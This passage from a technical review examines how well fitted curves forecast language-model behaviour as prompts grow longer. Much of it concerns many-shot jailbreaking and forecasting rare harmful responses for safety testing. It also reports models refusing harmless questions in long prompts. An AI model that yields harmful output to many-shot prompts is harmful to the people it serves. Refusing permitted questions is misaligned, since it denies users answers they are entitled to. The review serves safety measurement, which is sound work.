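Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) came closest to such a test on real models in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*. They used 12 versions of Llama 2, with 7 or 13 billion weights and context windows of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. The prompts contained up to 511 worked examples of arithmetic, common-sense questions or translation into English.

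They fitted the score on each task directly, without using NLL. For a given model, their formula amounts to

score = M·(1 − e^(−B·t^β))

where t is the length of the prompt in tokens and B and β are fitted constants. M is a ceiling that depends on how much computing power went into training the model. An additional term cuts the predicted score to almost zero once the prompt is longer than the context window.

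To test forecasts, Montgomery and colleagues refitted the formula using only prompts of up to 10,000 tokens, then predicted the scores for longer prompts. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average absolute error.

| Task | All prompts fitted | Prompts over 10,000 tokens, left out of the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.010 | 0.017 |
| Common sense | 0.037 | 0.067 |
| Translation | 0.007 | 0.006 |

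An error of 0.067 is nearly 7 percentage points, and the other two errors are small. This is real evidence that a curve for an ordinary task can hold beyond the prompts used to fit it. But the test was easier than it looks, for several reasons:

- **Distance.** Judging by the reported lengths of the examples, 511 arithmetic examples take about 39,000 tokens on average. The longest arithmetic forecasts therefore reached about four times the cutoff.
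- **Overfull windows.** Four of the 12 models have windows of about 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, so every held-out prompt was too long for them. If the averages include these models, part of the low error comes from correctly predicting scores near zero.
- **Early levelling off.** Montgomery and colleagues found that scores stopped improving after relatively few examples. Once a curve is flat, a forecast of no further change does well too.

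They also warn that their assumptions may not hold for many-shot jailbreaking. The models date from 2023. No published study appears to have fitted a curve to a short range of shot counts and tested its predictions over a much longer range on a model with a million-token context window.

Apart from the crossover correlations, all these tests measure how well the fits predict the curve's height at a given length. Anil and colleagues wanted to predict the length at which the curve reaches a given height, but that length is less certain where the curve is flat. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* reports a case, with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, in which reaching a given error took either 17 or 9.2 more examples, depending on how the curve is drawn.

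### Forecasts for more queries

Researchers have scored forecasts more thoroughly when extrapolating to more queries than when extrapolating to more shots. A behaviour that never appears in a test of 1,000 queries may still appear when millions of people use the model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the worst of these cases from small tests.

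Their method starts by measuring, for each test query, the probability p that the model's response shows the behaviour. They convert this into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed each score. Finally, they fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it. This is equivalent to assuming that

−ln Q(n) = C·n^(−α)

where Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds. The right-hand side is the shot-count power law without a floor, except that n now counts queries.

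Suppose one query in 100 has a probability Q above 0.0001% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.01%. At these two thresholds, −ln Q is 13.8 and 9.2, so it falls by a factor of 1.5 with each tenfold increase in queries. The formula predicts a probability of about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information, using several Claude models. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to make each forecast and compared most of the forecasts with results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

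| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among all queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance that at least one response shows the behaviour | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The last row uses forecasts from 1,000 queries. For that measure, the team drew queries repeatedly from their collection to simulate up to 500,000.

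The line beat the baseline on all three measures, but its average error of 1.7 powers of ten is still a factor of 50. A minority of very bad forecasts must account for much of that error. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. A forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is, and the line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

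Most of these probabilities are for one particular response, so they have the same weakness as NLL. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful information. They forecast whether the probability of getting such information from the worst query would exceed 50%, and were right 75% of the time. They also forecast how often a model given different instructions would choose misaligned answers, such as power-seeking ones, to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve.

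These results don't carry over to shots, because adding shots changes how the model responds to each query. Sending more queries leaves those responses unchanged, and the forecast concerns only how extreme the worst one will be. Shot-count studies could still copy the design, which includes a baseline, a stated range and a count of how often the forecasts are too low.

Later tests of this kind of forecast have had mixed results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases each, and predicted the worst cases among 70% of the paraphrases from a random sample of the other 30%. The predictions were reliable, but the remaining set was only 2.3 times as large as the sample, and almost every request must have had paraphrases in both.

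*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the method of Jones and colleagues to toxic prompts from real users. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecasts were too low for all 11 models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

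Their analysis separates three sources of error. Random variation in the highest scores usually makes the forecast too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues had fewer underestimates than overestimates. If the true relation is curved, extending a straight line can make the forecast too high or too low. The forecast is too low when the small test misses a rare kind of query that is especially likely to cause the behaviour. A better formula may not fix this, because the common queries may provide little information about the rare ones. A shot-count forecast has a similar problem if long prompts trigger something that short ones don't.

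Schwarzer and Niekum addressed this by fine-tuning the model so that its worst cases fell closer to the line. For Qwen3 0.6B, a small open-weight model, this cut the squared error of the forecasts on held-out sets of toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of the 40 sets.

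## Where do the curves flatten, reverse or jump in longer contexts?

In all the formulas compared earlier, NLL falls or stays constant as shots are added. A floor lets them fit a curve that flattens, but no choice of constants can fit one where NLL starts rising. Long prompts produce both patterns on ordinary tasks, and some changes are so sudden that results from shorter prompts show no sign of them.

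### Translation examples up to a million tokens

In *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026) tested translation between English or Indonesian and two languages with little training data, Javanese and Sundanese. They started with 128 tokens of examples in the prompt and kept doubling the amount to about a million. Both models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M and Nemotron-8B-UltraLong-1M-Instruct, were small open models with million-token context windows. The researchers scored the translations with ChrF++, which measures how many short runs of characters and words a translation shares with a reference, and COMET-22, a neural network that predicts human ratings.

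ChrF++ and COMET-22 scores both rose at first, then levelled off after about 16,000 to 66,000 tokens of examples. The average gain was about 0.04 on ChrF++ and 0.05 to 0.06 on COMET-22, apparently on scales from 0 to 1. The scores dropped somewhere between half the context window and the full window. The drop was most abrupt for Qwen when the examples were sentences paired with their translations, and in some settings Qwen fell close to or below its score with no examples. Nemotron's scores fell less.

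A curve with a floor, fitted to the results up to 66,000 tokens, would predict a nearly flat line from there to a million. That forecast would hold for a while and then fail. It is hard to say exactly where it would fail because the number of tokens doubles between measurements, leaving only two in the second half of the window, at about 524,000 and 1,049,000 tokens. Some of the results at a million tokens also come from fewer than the usual five runs.

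The choice of examples doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since random selections gave about the same scores as taking examples in their original order. Qwen's outputs also became much longer near the limit, but cutting them short hardly changed the scores.

### Peaks and plateaus on other tasks

Agarwal and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro's translations from English into Bemba, a language spoken mainly in Zambia, improved almost steadily as they added examples. Their longest prompt had 997 examples and about 85,000 tokens, well short of the lengths at which Salim and colleagues saw a drop. They also took the examples and the test sentences from the same collection, which probably made the examples more useful.

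Their other tasks show how much the shape can vary on a single model:

| Task | Most shots tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising news articles (XSum) | 500, about 205,000 tokens | best at about 50 shots, then worse |
| Summarising articles from another collection (XLSum), with examples from XSum | 500 | keeps improving |
| Sorting lists of 16 numbers into two classes | 2,048 per class | best at the highest count |
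| The same with 32 or 64 numbers | 2,048 per class | slightly worse beyond 512 per class |
| Running parity of 20 binary digits | 8,192, about 540,000 tokens | improves almost steadily |

The longest parity prompts had more than twice as many tokens as the longest XSum prompts, yet the parity curve doesn't turn down. The two summarising tasks are a better comparison because both used examples from XSum. These prompts made the model worse at one task and better at the other, so neither the number of shots nor the prompt length can explain the decline on its own. On XSum, the model sometimes added invented dates and times to its summaries, although the examples contained none.

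The shape of the curve also depends on the source of the example solutions. Success on MATH declined beyond about 125 shots when people had written the solutions. With the model's own solutions, the success rate levelled off at around 25 shots and did not drop significantly up to 500. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't fully understand why more examples can hurt performance, and the NLL did not predict the decline.

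Newer studies suggest that models trained to reason at length before answering handle many worked solutions better. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 128 examples. Ordinary models improved steadily on classification tasks, but their results on mathematics and questions about detective stories were unstable and often got worse. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 lost accuracy on mathematics. Reasoning models mostly improved on mathematics. For example, Qwen3 14B went from 66% on geometry problems with 16 examples to 73% with 128, while writing 24% less reasoning per problem.

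Chung and colleagues also tested the same examples in five random orders. On reasoning tasks, accuracy varied more between orders as the number of examples grew, but on classification tasks it varied little. An error range estimated from short prompts would therefore be too narrow for long prompts on reasoning tasks.

Even reasoning models can stop improving early. In *MatheMagic* (2025), GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano had to work out altered rules of arithmetic from examples. They improved up to about 32 shots, then stayed level in tests of up to 512. On standard mathematics and science questions, *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) reports lower accuracy with 250 or 400 shots than with a few. The long prompts also led to more answers in the wrong format, which may explain part of the drop.

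Other changes are more abrupt. All the models in *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) improved, peaked and then declined as examples were added, with a sharp drop beyond 900. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), Qwen2.5 7B was by far the best of the tested models with 4 examples of MNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, but the worst with 128. The other models did not do this, and changing how the examples were selected did not prevent it.

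Curves can also jump upwards. Agarwal and colleagues gave Gemini sentences from financial news with the sentiment labels swapped (for example, "negative" became "neutral"). As the number of shots grew, the model's confidence in its answers first fell, then rose sharply and levelled off. Its accuracy eventually came close to its accuracy with the normal labels. A forecast based on the first few points would have wrongly predicted that confidence would keep falling. This matters for safety training, where the examples also have to overcome an existing tendency.

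### What leaving out the end of the window does

Arora and colleagues fitted only the first 90% of each curve because many models did worse near the end of the context window. This is reasonable for comparing formulas, because none of the candidates can reverse direction, and a few bad points at the end would distort all the fits.

The fitted curve describes how the model would behave without the decline, and the reported errors exclude the part of the window where the decline occurred, so they don't show how well the curve forecasts a full window. That part is about 800 tokens of an 8,192-token window. The same share of a million-token window would be about 100,000 tokens, enough for nearly 300 shots of 340 tokens each.

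A forecast that ignores the decline will be too optimistic about a useful skill, but it could be too high or too low for unwanted behaviour. A model that has trouble with long prompts may be worse at picking up the behaviour from the examples, but its safety training may also work less well. So a developer can't assume that the excluded part of the window is safer than the curve suggests.

There is also no reason to expect 90% to be the right cutoff elsewhere. In the translation tests, that cutoff would have removed the measurement at a million tokens but kept the one at 524,000, by which point some of the curves may already have been falling. It would be more informative to plot the measurements from the whole window, mark the ones used in the fit, and report the error separately for the rest.

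### Attention spread over more tokens

Salim and colleagues suggest that the models' attention becomes spread too thinly. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by their sum to get the token's weight. Every additional token increases the sum, which leaves less weight for the others.

Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, call this score dilution. Suppose one token contains the information the model needs, and its score is higher than that of each of m other tokens by an amount Δ. Its weight is then

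1/(1 + m·e^(−Δ))

The table uses a Δ of 5.

| Other tokens | Weight on the token that matters |
|---|---|
| 100 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.15% |

With ten times as many tokens, the gap Δ has to grow by ln 10, or about 2.3, to keep the weight at 60%. Bansal and colleagues prove that in the worst case the gap must grow with the logarithm of the prompt's length, and argue that a model with fixed parameters can't reliably achieve this.

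They tested the idea on two artificial search tasks, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In one, the model had to find and fix a faulty line of code among 5 to 10,000 lines, with the fault staying the same as the surrounding text grew. In the other, it had to find the one wrong entry in a bank log of 25 to 500 transactions. Accuracy fell sharply on both tasks as the inputs grew. Letting the model reason in writing first helped with short inputs, but the benefit almost disappeared with long ones. This fits the theory, because the model still relies on the same diluted attention to find the fault while it reasons.

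These results show that long inputs make the search harder, but not that dilution is the reason. Bansal and colleagues provide better evidence for dilution. They briefly trained the model on each input, changing only the weights that determine how a token scores earlier ones. This raised accuracy more than using the same amount of computing for written reasoning. However, training on a text may also help in ways other than reducing dilution.

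Dilution can't be the whole explanation. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text between a problem and the question about it. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the relevant text and question word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when they blocked all attention to the irrelevant tokens, so those tokens could not have caused dilution. They found a similar decline with the problem directly before the question, which suggests that the distance between the two doesn't explain the result either.

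The effect of length differed widely between models and tasks. With 30,000 blank spaces as padding, GPT-4o lost between 0 and 7 percentage points on four tasks. Claude 3.5 lost 68 points on a general-knowledge test, while Gemini gained 6 on arithmetic word problems. The effect measured on one model is therefore not a reliable correction for another model's curve.

It is also unclear how far dilution applies to shots. In the search tasks, only one passage is relevant and the rest are distractions. When all the shots illustrate the same rule, as with the hotel sentences, spreading attention over more of them loses nothing, and in the toy model of Anil and colleagues it makes the average more accurate. Dilution should do more harm when only a few of the shots are relevant to the final question, as with a varied set of mathematics problems.

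Chung and colleagues' contrast between classification and reasoning fits this account, but another of their results fits less well. If irrelevant examples were drowning out the relevant ones, choosing the examples most similar to the final question should help. This helped on a classification task, but on the reasoning tasks it gave worse results than choosing the least similar examples. Chung and colleagues point out that two problems can look alike and still need different methods, so similar wording may be a poor guide to relevance.

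### Refusals in long prompts

Anil and colleagues saw no plateau in many-shot jailbreaking up to nearly 70,000 tokens. But a 2025 study that went up to 128,000 tokens found that success rates rose, fell and rose again, and followed total length more closely than the number of shots. Another 2025 study found no steady rise on smaller open models.

Prompt length can change how often a model refuses, even when the prompt contains no examples of unwanted behaviour. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a search engine. They added irrelevant text to the prompts to imitate the material that builds up while an agent works, and counted how often the models refused harmful tasks.

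GPT-4.1 nano refused about 5% of the tasks with no added text and about 40% with 200,000 added tokens, but its refusal rate was lower at 800,000 than at 200,000. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate dipped slightly, then jumped as the prompt approached the model's limit. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length tested. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the prompt grew. Hadeliya and colleagues report its rate at 200,000 tokens as about 10% in their abstract but as half the original rate in their results section, so the size of that fall is uncertain.

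A higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean safety training is working better. GPT-4.1 nano's score on harmless versions of the tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused many of the refusals.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, shows that models can start refusing harmless questions in long prompts. He gave five models descriptions of an invented world and asked them about it. Some questions contained a false statement that the model should have corrected. The table shows how often it declined to answer instead.

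| Model | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% | 70% | 90% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen 27B | 1% | 0% | 13% | 36% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 4% | 10% | 9% | 15% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 6% | 32% | 22% | 58% | 79% |

The rates generally rise as prompts approach each model's maximum length, but the rise is uneven and starts at very different lengths across models. Gemini declined to answer a third of the questions at 256,000 tokens, with no sign of this in its results up to 64,000. A judge that counts every non-answer as a refusal would record this as safer behaviour.

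Claude Haiku's simple recall dropped just as suddenly. All five models answered 98% to 100% of factual questions correctly at 2,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, Haiku's accuracy fell to between 82% and 87% when the facts were in prose, tables or formatted lists, and to 38% when the same facts were in unformatted lists. The context length at which a curve breaks may therefore depend on the prompt's layout, which researchers seldom vary.

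### Holding length fixed

A break in a shot-count curve can come from the number of shots or from the length of the prompt, and comparing tasks of different lengths doesn't show which. In *CL-bench* (2026), most models solved about 25% to 35% of tasks with up to 4,000 tokens of context but only 5% to 10% of those with more than 32,000. But the longer tasks contain more to learn, so they may just be harder.

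Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, made a more useful comparison with Ministral 3 8B, a small model from Mistral, on problems from MATH. They used examples of different lengths:

| Examples | Average prompt length | Correct | Gave the answer to an example instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 shorter ones | 3,859 tokens | 68.1% | 15.1% |
| 1 longer one | 3,807 tokens | 68.5% | 14.9% |
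| 3 longer ones | 11,112 tokens | 26.5% | 64.3% |

Prompts of nearly equal length gave the same accuracy with one example as with three. With three examples, accuracy was far lower on the longer prompt, mainly because the model often answered one of the example problems instead of the final one. This suggests that length mattered more than the number of examples, but the longer examples also came from harder problems, so length was not the only difference. With no examples, the model got 87.5% right.

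In another test, Zhang and colleagues used a reworded version of the final problem, with its solution, as the example. One copy raised accuracy a great deal. More copies raised it further at first, but with enough of them accuracy fell below the level with no examples. The extra copies contained nothing irrelevant or wrong, so the decline must have come from the length or the repetition.

A researcher can separate the effect of the number of shots from the effect of prompt length by padding every prompt to the same length and varying only the number of shots. Suppose each shot takes 100 tokens and the log-odds of success are −1 + 0.5·ln n − L/50,000, where n is the number of shots and L is the prompt's length in tokens.

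| Shots | Success rate, no padding | Success rate, padded to 102,400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 5% |
| 16 | 59% | 16% |
| 64 | 72% | 28% |
| 256 | 78% | 43% |
| 1,024 | 60% | 60% |

The success rate rises with every added shot when prompts are padded to a fixed length, but without padding it peaks at 250 shots and then falls as the prompts get longer. Extending the log-odds trend from unpadded prompts at 16 and 64 shots would miss this decline and forecast a success rate of about 90% at 1,024 shots, because prompt length barely lowers the rate at 64 shots.

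The reverse experiment keeps the number of shots fixed and adds padding, which directly measures how much length hurts performance. A third experiment measures the whole curve again with longer shots. In this invented case, doubling each shot to 200 tokens moves the peak from 250 shots to 125, which is still 25,000 tokens. If the number of shots were the cause, the peak would stay at 250 shots.

Padding is never completely neutral. Hadeliya and colleagues got different scores from random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles and descriptions of other tasks, so it is worth trying several kinds. The final questions should also be the same at every length. Eliav used new questions for each length but repeated a fixed set of 20 as a check. One model's recall seemed to improve from 90% to 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, but it did not improve on the fixed set, so the apparent gain came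 from easier questions.

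## Does a curve fitted on one task hold for another?

Suppose a researcher has measured a full curve for the hotel sentences and now wants to sort emails into complaints and enquiries. The new curve may have the same shape but a different exponent, or the same exponent but a different intercept, so the shape, exponent and intercept each need separate evidence.

### The shape

The six ordinary question sets that Anil and colleagues tested differ a lot. LogiQA tests logical reasoning about short passages, and Winogrande tests the ability to work out which of two things a word such as "it" refers to. CREAK consists of claims to mark true or false. TriviaQA covers trivia, CommonsenseQA covers common sense, and TruthfulQA contains questions that many people get wrong. On the base model behind Claude 2.0, all six NLL curves were roughly straight on log-log axes, although they lay at very different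 heights.

Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, found power laws in a task without questions. They simulated simple systems, such as a chaotic model of population growth, and wrote out about 1,000 successive values as text. They then compared Llama 2 13B's predictions of the next value with the system's true rule. Each additional value counts as a shot. For most systems, the error fell roughly as a power law, with a different exponent for each.

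The exceptions were two kinds of random walk, one of them a standard model of share prices. Their curves levelled off after about 100 values. Liu and colleagues attribute this to random walks continually drifting into new ranges, while the other systems settle into a stable pattern. If they are right, forecasters should expect a fitted curve to be less reliable whenever the later examples in a prompt come from a different distribution than the early ones. They can check for this before measuring anything.

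Other tasks don't follow even a rough power law. Some translation curves rose, levelled off and then fell. *Embodied Task Agents Can Perform Fine Manipulation through Tactile In-Context Learning* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra one, two or four complete demonstrations of robot tasks. Going from two to four raised the success rate for pulling out a key but lowered it for inserting a tube and lifting a bottle. Each task had 100 trials, so small changes could be due to chance. Still, a power law is only a sensible first guess for a new task, and a better one for NLL than for success rates.

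### Exponents and the length of the answer

Anil and colleagues point out that their four categories of forbidden requests have similar exponents despite very different content. Those exponents are at most about 0.08. The curves for the yes/no personality questions are far steeper. Their NLLs range from about 10 to 0.001, and a curve that fell across that whole range in 128 shots would have an average slope of −1.9 on log-log axes.

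Much of this gap could come from differences in answer length, because the NLL is summed over the whole answer, which is one word for a personality question and up to a few paragraphs for a forbidden request. The exponent measures proportional change in the NLL, so it looks smaller when the examples don't affect part of the NLL.

In every row of the table below, the examples reduce one part of the NLL from 4 to 0.5, following 4n^(−0.5). The rows differ only in the fixed amount of NLL from wording that the examples don't make more predictable. The apparent exponent comes from a straight line between the two points.

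| Fixed NLL from wording | NLL at 1 shot | NLL at 64 shots | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 44.0 | 40.5 | 0.020 |
| 400 | 404.0 | 400.5 | 0.002 |

The model learns the same thing at the same speed in every row. A fit that includes a floor could recover the exponent of 0.5 in the last row by setting K to 400, but only if the measurements were precise enough to show the curvature in a drop of 3.5. Dividing the NLL by the number of tokens, as Ackerman and Panickssery did, doesn't help because it multiplies the whole curve by a constant, which changes the intercept but not the slope.

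Answer length more than explains the gap between the two kinds of test. If an answer's NLL started at 500 and fell by 10 over 128 shots, the apparent exponent would be 0.004. The real NLL for forbidden requests falls faster than that, by as much as 160, probably because the examples also make the style of the answers more predictable. The NLL for the personality questions falls by only about 10. The long answers therefore improve more in absolute terms but less in proportion, and neither comparison shows which behaviour the model learns faster.

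One model wrote the sample answers for all four categories, presumably in much the same style, which also weakens the evidence that exponents carry over between categories. The similar exponents may mainly reflect how quickly Claude 2.0 picked up that style. Even so, Claude 2.0's success rates at 128 shots differed widely between the categories.

No published experiment appears to vary the length of the answers while keeping the task the same. Arora and colleagues came closest when, to save money, they scored harmful requests on a short, fixed opening of the answer instead of the whole text. The table shows the learning efficiency κ they estimated for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the NRMSE of the Bayesian formula on each test set.

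| Test set | Efficiency κ | NRMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissism questions | 0.026 | 0.02 |
| Harmful requests | 0.035 | 0.19 |
| Psychopathy questions | 0.064 | 0.01 |
| Machiavellianism questions | 0.067 | 0.02 |
| CREAK | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| LogiQA | 1.54 | 0.13 |

With most of the wording removed, the harmful requests fall among the personality questions. This is only weak evidence that answer length causes most of the gap, because the formula fits the harmful requests poorly and κ only partly determines the speed of learning. That speed also depends on how much more likely the examples are under the target task than under its rival.

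The LogiQA figure probably means very little. All four formulas that Arora and colleagues compared have the same NRMSE on LogiQA, 0.1278. We would expect this if the curve were nearly flat and almost all the error were noise, and a flat curve gives almost no information about κ.

The three sets of personality questions make a cleaner comparison because they share a format and have one-word answers, but κ is still about 2.5 times lower for narcissism than for the other two. Bigelow and colleagues found the same ordering on the same model with a different formula. The model took more shots to adopt narcissism than any of the other four traits in their main tests. They suggest that the narcissism statements are a weaker signal of the trait. The task with swapped sentiment labels needed many more shots than the personality questions. Their formula fitted all these tasks well, but they estimated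 its constants separately for each one.

An exponent also depends on how error is measured. If an error shrinks as n^(−0.5), its square shrinks as n^(−1), even though the model is learning no faster. Liu and colleagues scored predictable systems by squared error and random ones by a distance between probability distributions, so exponents from the two groups are not directly comparable.

### The intercept and the layout of the prompt

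Even on the same task, the intercept can change if the prompt is formatted differently. Anil and colleagues changed the speaker labels in three ways on the test with insulting replies, and the intercept moved substantially while the slope stayed nearly the same. Consistent with this, the model's internal representations of unfamiliar labels became more like those of the usual labels over the first few examples, so the model seems to adjust to a new format early in the prompt.

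When the exponent α is small, a shift in the intercept C can greatly change the number of shots needed to reach a target. With a floor of zero, raising C by 10% multiplies that number by 1.1^(1/α), which is 1.2 when α is 0.5 and 3.3 when α is 0.08. A researcher who changes the layout after fitting a curve therefore has to measure the intercept again.

The evidence that the slope stays the same is imprecise. The NLLs in this test are around 120 to 140, so all the slopes are shallow. Without error bars, two lines that look parallel on a plot could easily have exponents of 0.05 and 0.04. Cutting the NLL by a fifth would take three times as many shots with the smaller exponent.

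### Examples from a different topic

The curves so far come from prompts in which the examples and the final question belong to the same task. Anil and colleagues also tested prompts in which they differ. When the final question was about deception, examples about discrimination alone were ineffective, but examples drawn from all the categories except deception worked about as well as deception examples. In most categories, mixed examples from other topics worked less well than matching ones, but the success rate still rose with the number of examples.

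The hotel sentences show why the variety of examples might matter more than their number. Suppose every "green" example is about a waiter, and the final sentence is about the porter. The examples fit the rules "green means staff" and "green means waiters" equally well, so adding more of them doesn't help distinguish the two. If the model assigns both rules equal probability, the probability of "green" stays at 50% and the NLL at 0.69, whether the prompt has ten such examples or ten thousand. A few examples about cleaners and receptionists would show which rule applies.

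*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* shows that a shot is not a fixed unit of evidence, so 100 shots of one task may provide only as much evidence as ten of another. In its task, the learner has to work out whether a hidden operation in arithmetic modulo 17 is addition, subtraction or multiplication. For the pair 0 and 0, all three give 0, so that example doesn't help identify the operation. When the examples did distinguish the operations, the evidence for the right one grew in proportion to their number, at a rate within 0.8% of the value calculated in advance. That value could be calculated because every alternative was known, which is almost never true of a real task.

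Examples from a different task can be almost useless, even when they demonstrate that task well. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) tested a robot controller that learns a task from 20 demonstrations. Replacing them with 20 demonstrations of a different task cut the success rate from 26.2% to 0.6% on eight tasks, and from 87.9% to 1.7% on 12 others that the controller normally handled well. Each replacement set came from a single task, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mixture of tasks would have done better.

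A developer who runs a safety test with examples from only one unrelated topic may see a flat curve and wrongly conclude that the model resists long prompts in general. The mismatch experiments report success rates rather than NLL, so they don't show whether a mismatch lowers the exponent or raises the floor. In the waiter example it raises the floor, so no constant from a curve fitted on matching examples would give the right forecast.

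### What to borrow and what to measure

The power law is worth trying first on a new task, as long as the later examples will resemble the early ones. Reusing an exponent from another task is much riskier, and makes sense only if the two tasks have answers of similar length and style, use the same measure, and have examples that are about equally informative. The personality questions meet the first two conditions but still differ in how fast performance improves with more examples.

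Suppose a researcher borrows an exponent of 0.5 from another task, assumes a floor of zero, and measures the new task once, getting an NLL of 1.00 at 16 shots. The researcher would then forecast an NLL of 0.05 at 6,400 shots. The table shows what happens if the true exponent is slightly different.

| True exponent | NLL at 256 shots | Shots needed for an NLL of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 28,600 |
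| 0.5 | 0.25 | 6,400 |
| 0.6 | 0.19 | 2,400 |

An error of 0.1 in the exponent changes the answer by a factor of 2.7 to 4.5. A second measurement at 256 shots would easily separate the three cases, and it takes very little compute when the task's examples are short. The borrowed exponent can then serve as a check. If the new task's slope is very different, the researcher should find out whether the answers are longer or the examples less informative before trusting either curve.

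The intercept and the floor have to be measured again for every task and every prompt layout. The floor depends on the question set and is hard to estimate from short prompts, so a forecast for thousands of shots on a new task needs at least some measurements at several hundred shots.

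## Does a curve fitted on one model hold for a larger or retrained one?

Measuring a new task at several hundred shots requires a model that already exists. A developer planning a larger model, or another round of safety training, has to forecast the curve using a rule for how C, α and K change when the weights change.

### Larger models

Anil and colleagues fitted a separate power law to each of five model sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. Larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer shots to reach the same probability of the unwanted behaviour. Anil and colleagues warn that larger models may therefore be more vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking.

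This gives only the direction of the change. The exponents appear only as slopes on a plot, and the models are labeled from "tiny" to "huge" instead of by parameter count, so readers can't work out how much the exponent rises when a model becomes ten times larger.

An appendix to the same paper proposes a joint law for the number of shots, n, and the number of parameters, N:

NLL = Cₙ·(1 + n/n_c)^(−αₙ) + C_N·(1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)

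The first term is the bounded power law without its floor. The second term replaces the floor and shrinks as the model grows. All model sizes share the same six constants, so the exponent for shots, αₙ, does not depend on model size.

Anil and colleagues fitted this law to four models with up to 52 billion parameters, from a family older than Claude 2.0. They report accurate fits on TruthfulQA and GSM8K, but the law failed on the psychopathy questions. It uses only six constants, whereas separate bounded power laws for the four models would need 16. But the researchers fitted all four sizes together and did not try to predict the largest from the other three.

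The two results have different implications for a larger successor. The table starts with a hypothetical current model whose curve is 4n^(−0.4) + 0.4, and shows one successor whose exponent rises to 0.5 and another whose floor falls to 0.2.

| Shots | Current model | Successor with exponent 0.5 | Successor with floor 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.40 | 4.40 | 4.20 |
| 16 | 1.72 | 1.40 | 1.52 |
| 256 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
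| 4,096 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 65,536 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

At 256 shots the two successors have almost the same NLL. The one with the larger exponent approaches the old limit sooner but never goes below it. The one with the lower floor reduces the NLL by 0.2 at every length, which matters most in long prompts because the floor makes up most of the NLL there. It reaches an NLL of 0.3, or a probability of 74%, at about 10,100 shots, while the original model and the other successor never reach that level.

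A lower floor can also make the exponent look larger. In the earlier example, the fixed wording contributed a floor of 4 to the NLL, which reduced the apparent exponent from 0.5 to 0.14. If a larger model lowered that floor to 0.5, the apparent exponent would rise to 0.36, although αₙ would be 0.5 in both models. Someone who fits straight lines would wrongly conclude that larger models learn faster from examples, even if the joint law were exactly right.

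Answer length may explain why the joint law works on only some tasks. The plotted NLLs are roughly 8 to 18 for TruthfulQA and 60 to 140 for GSM8K, so much of each total probably comes from wording. A larger model predicts wording better at any number of shots, and a separate size term describes that improvement. The psychopathy questions have one-word answers with no such wording to predict, so any effect of size has to appear elsewhere in the curve.

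### Trends across sizes

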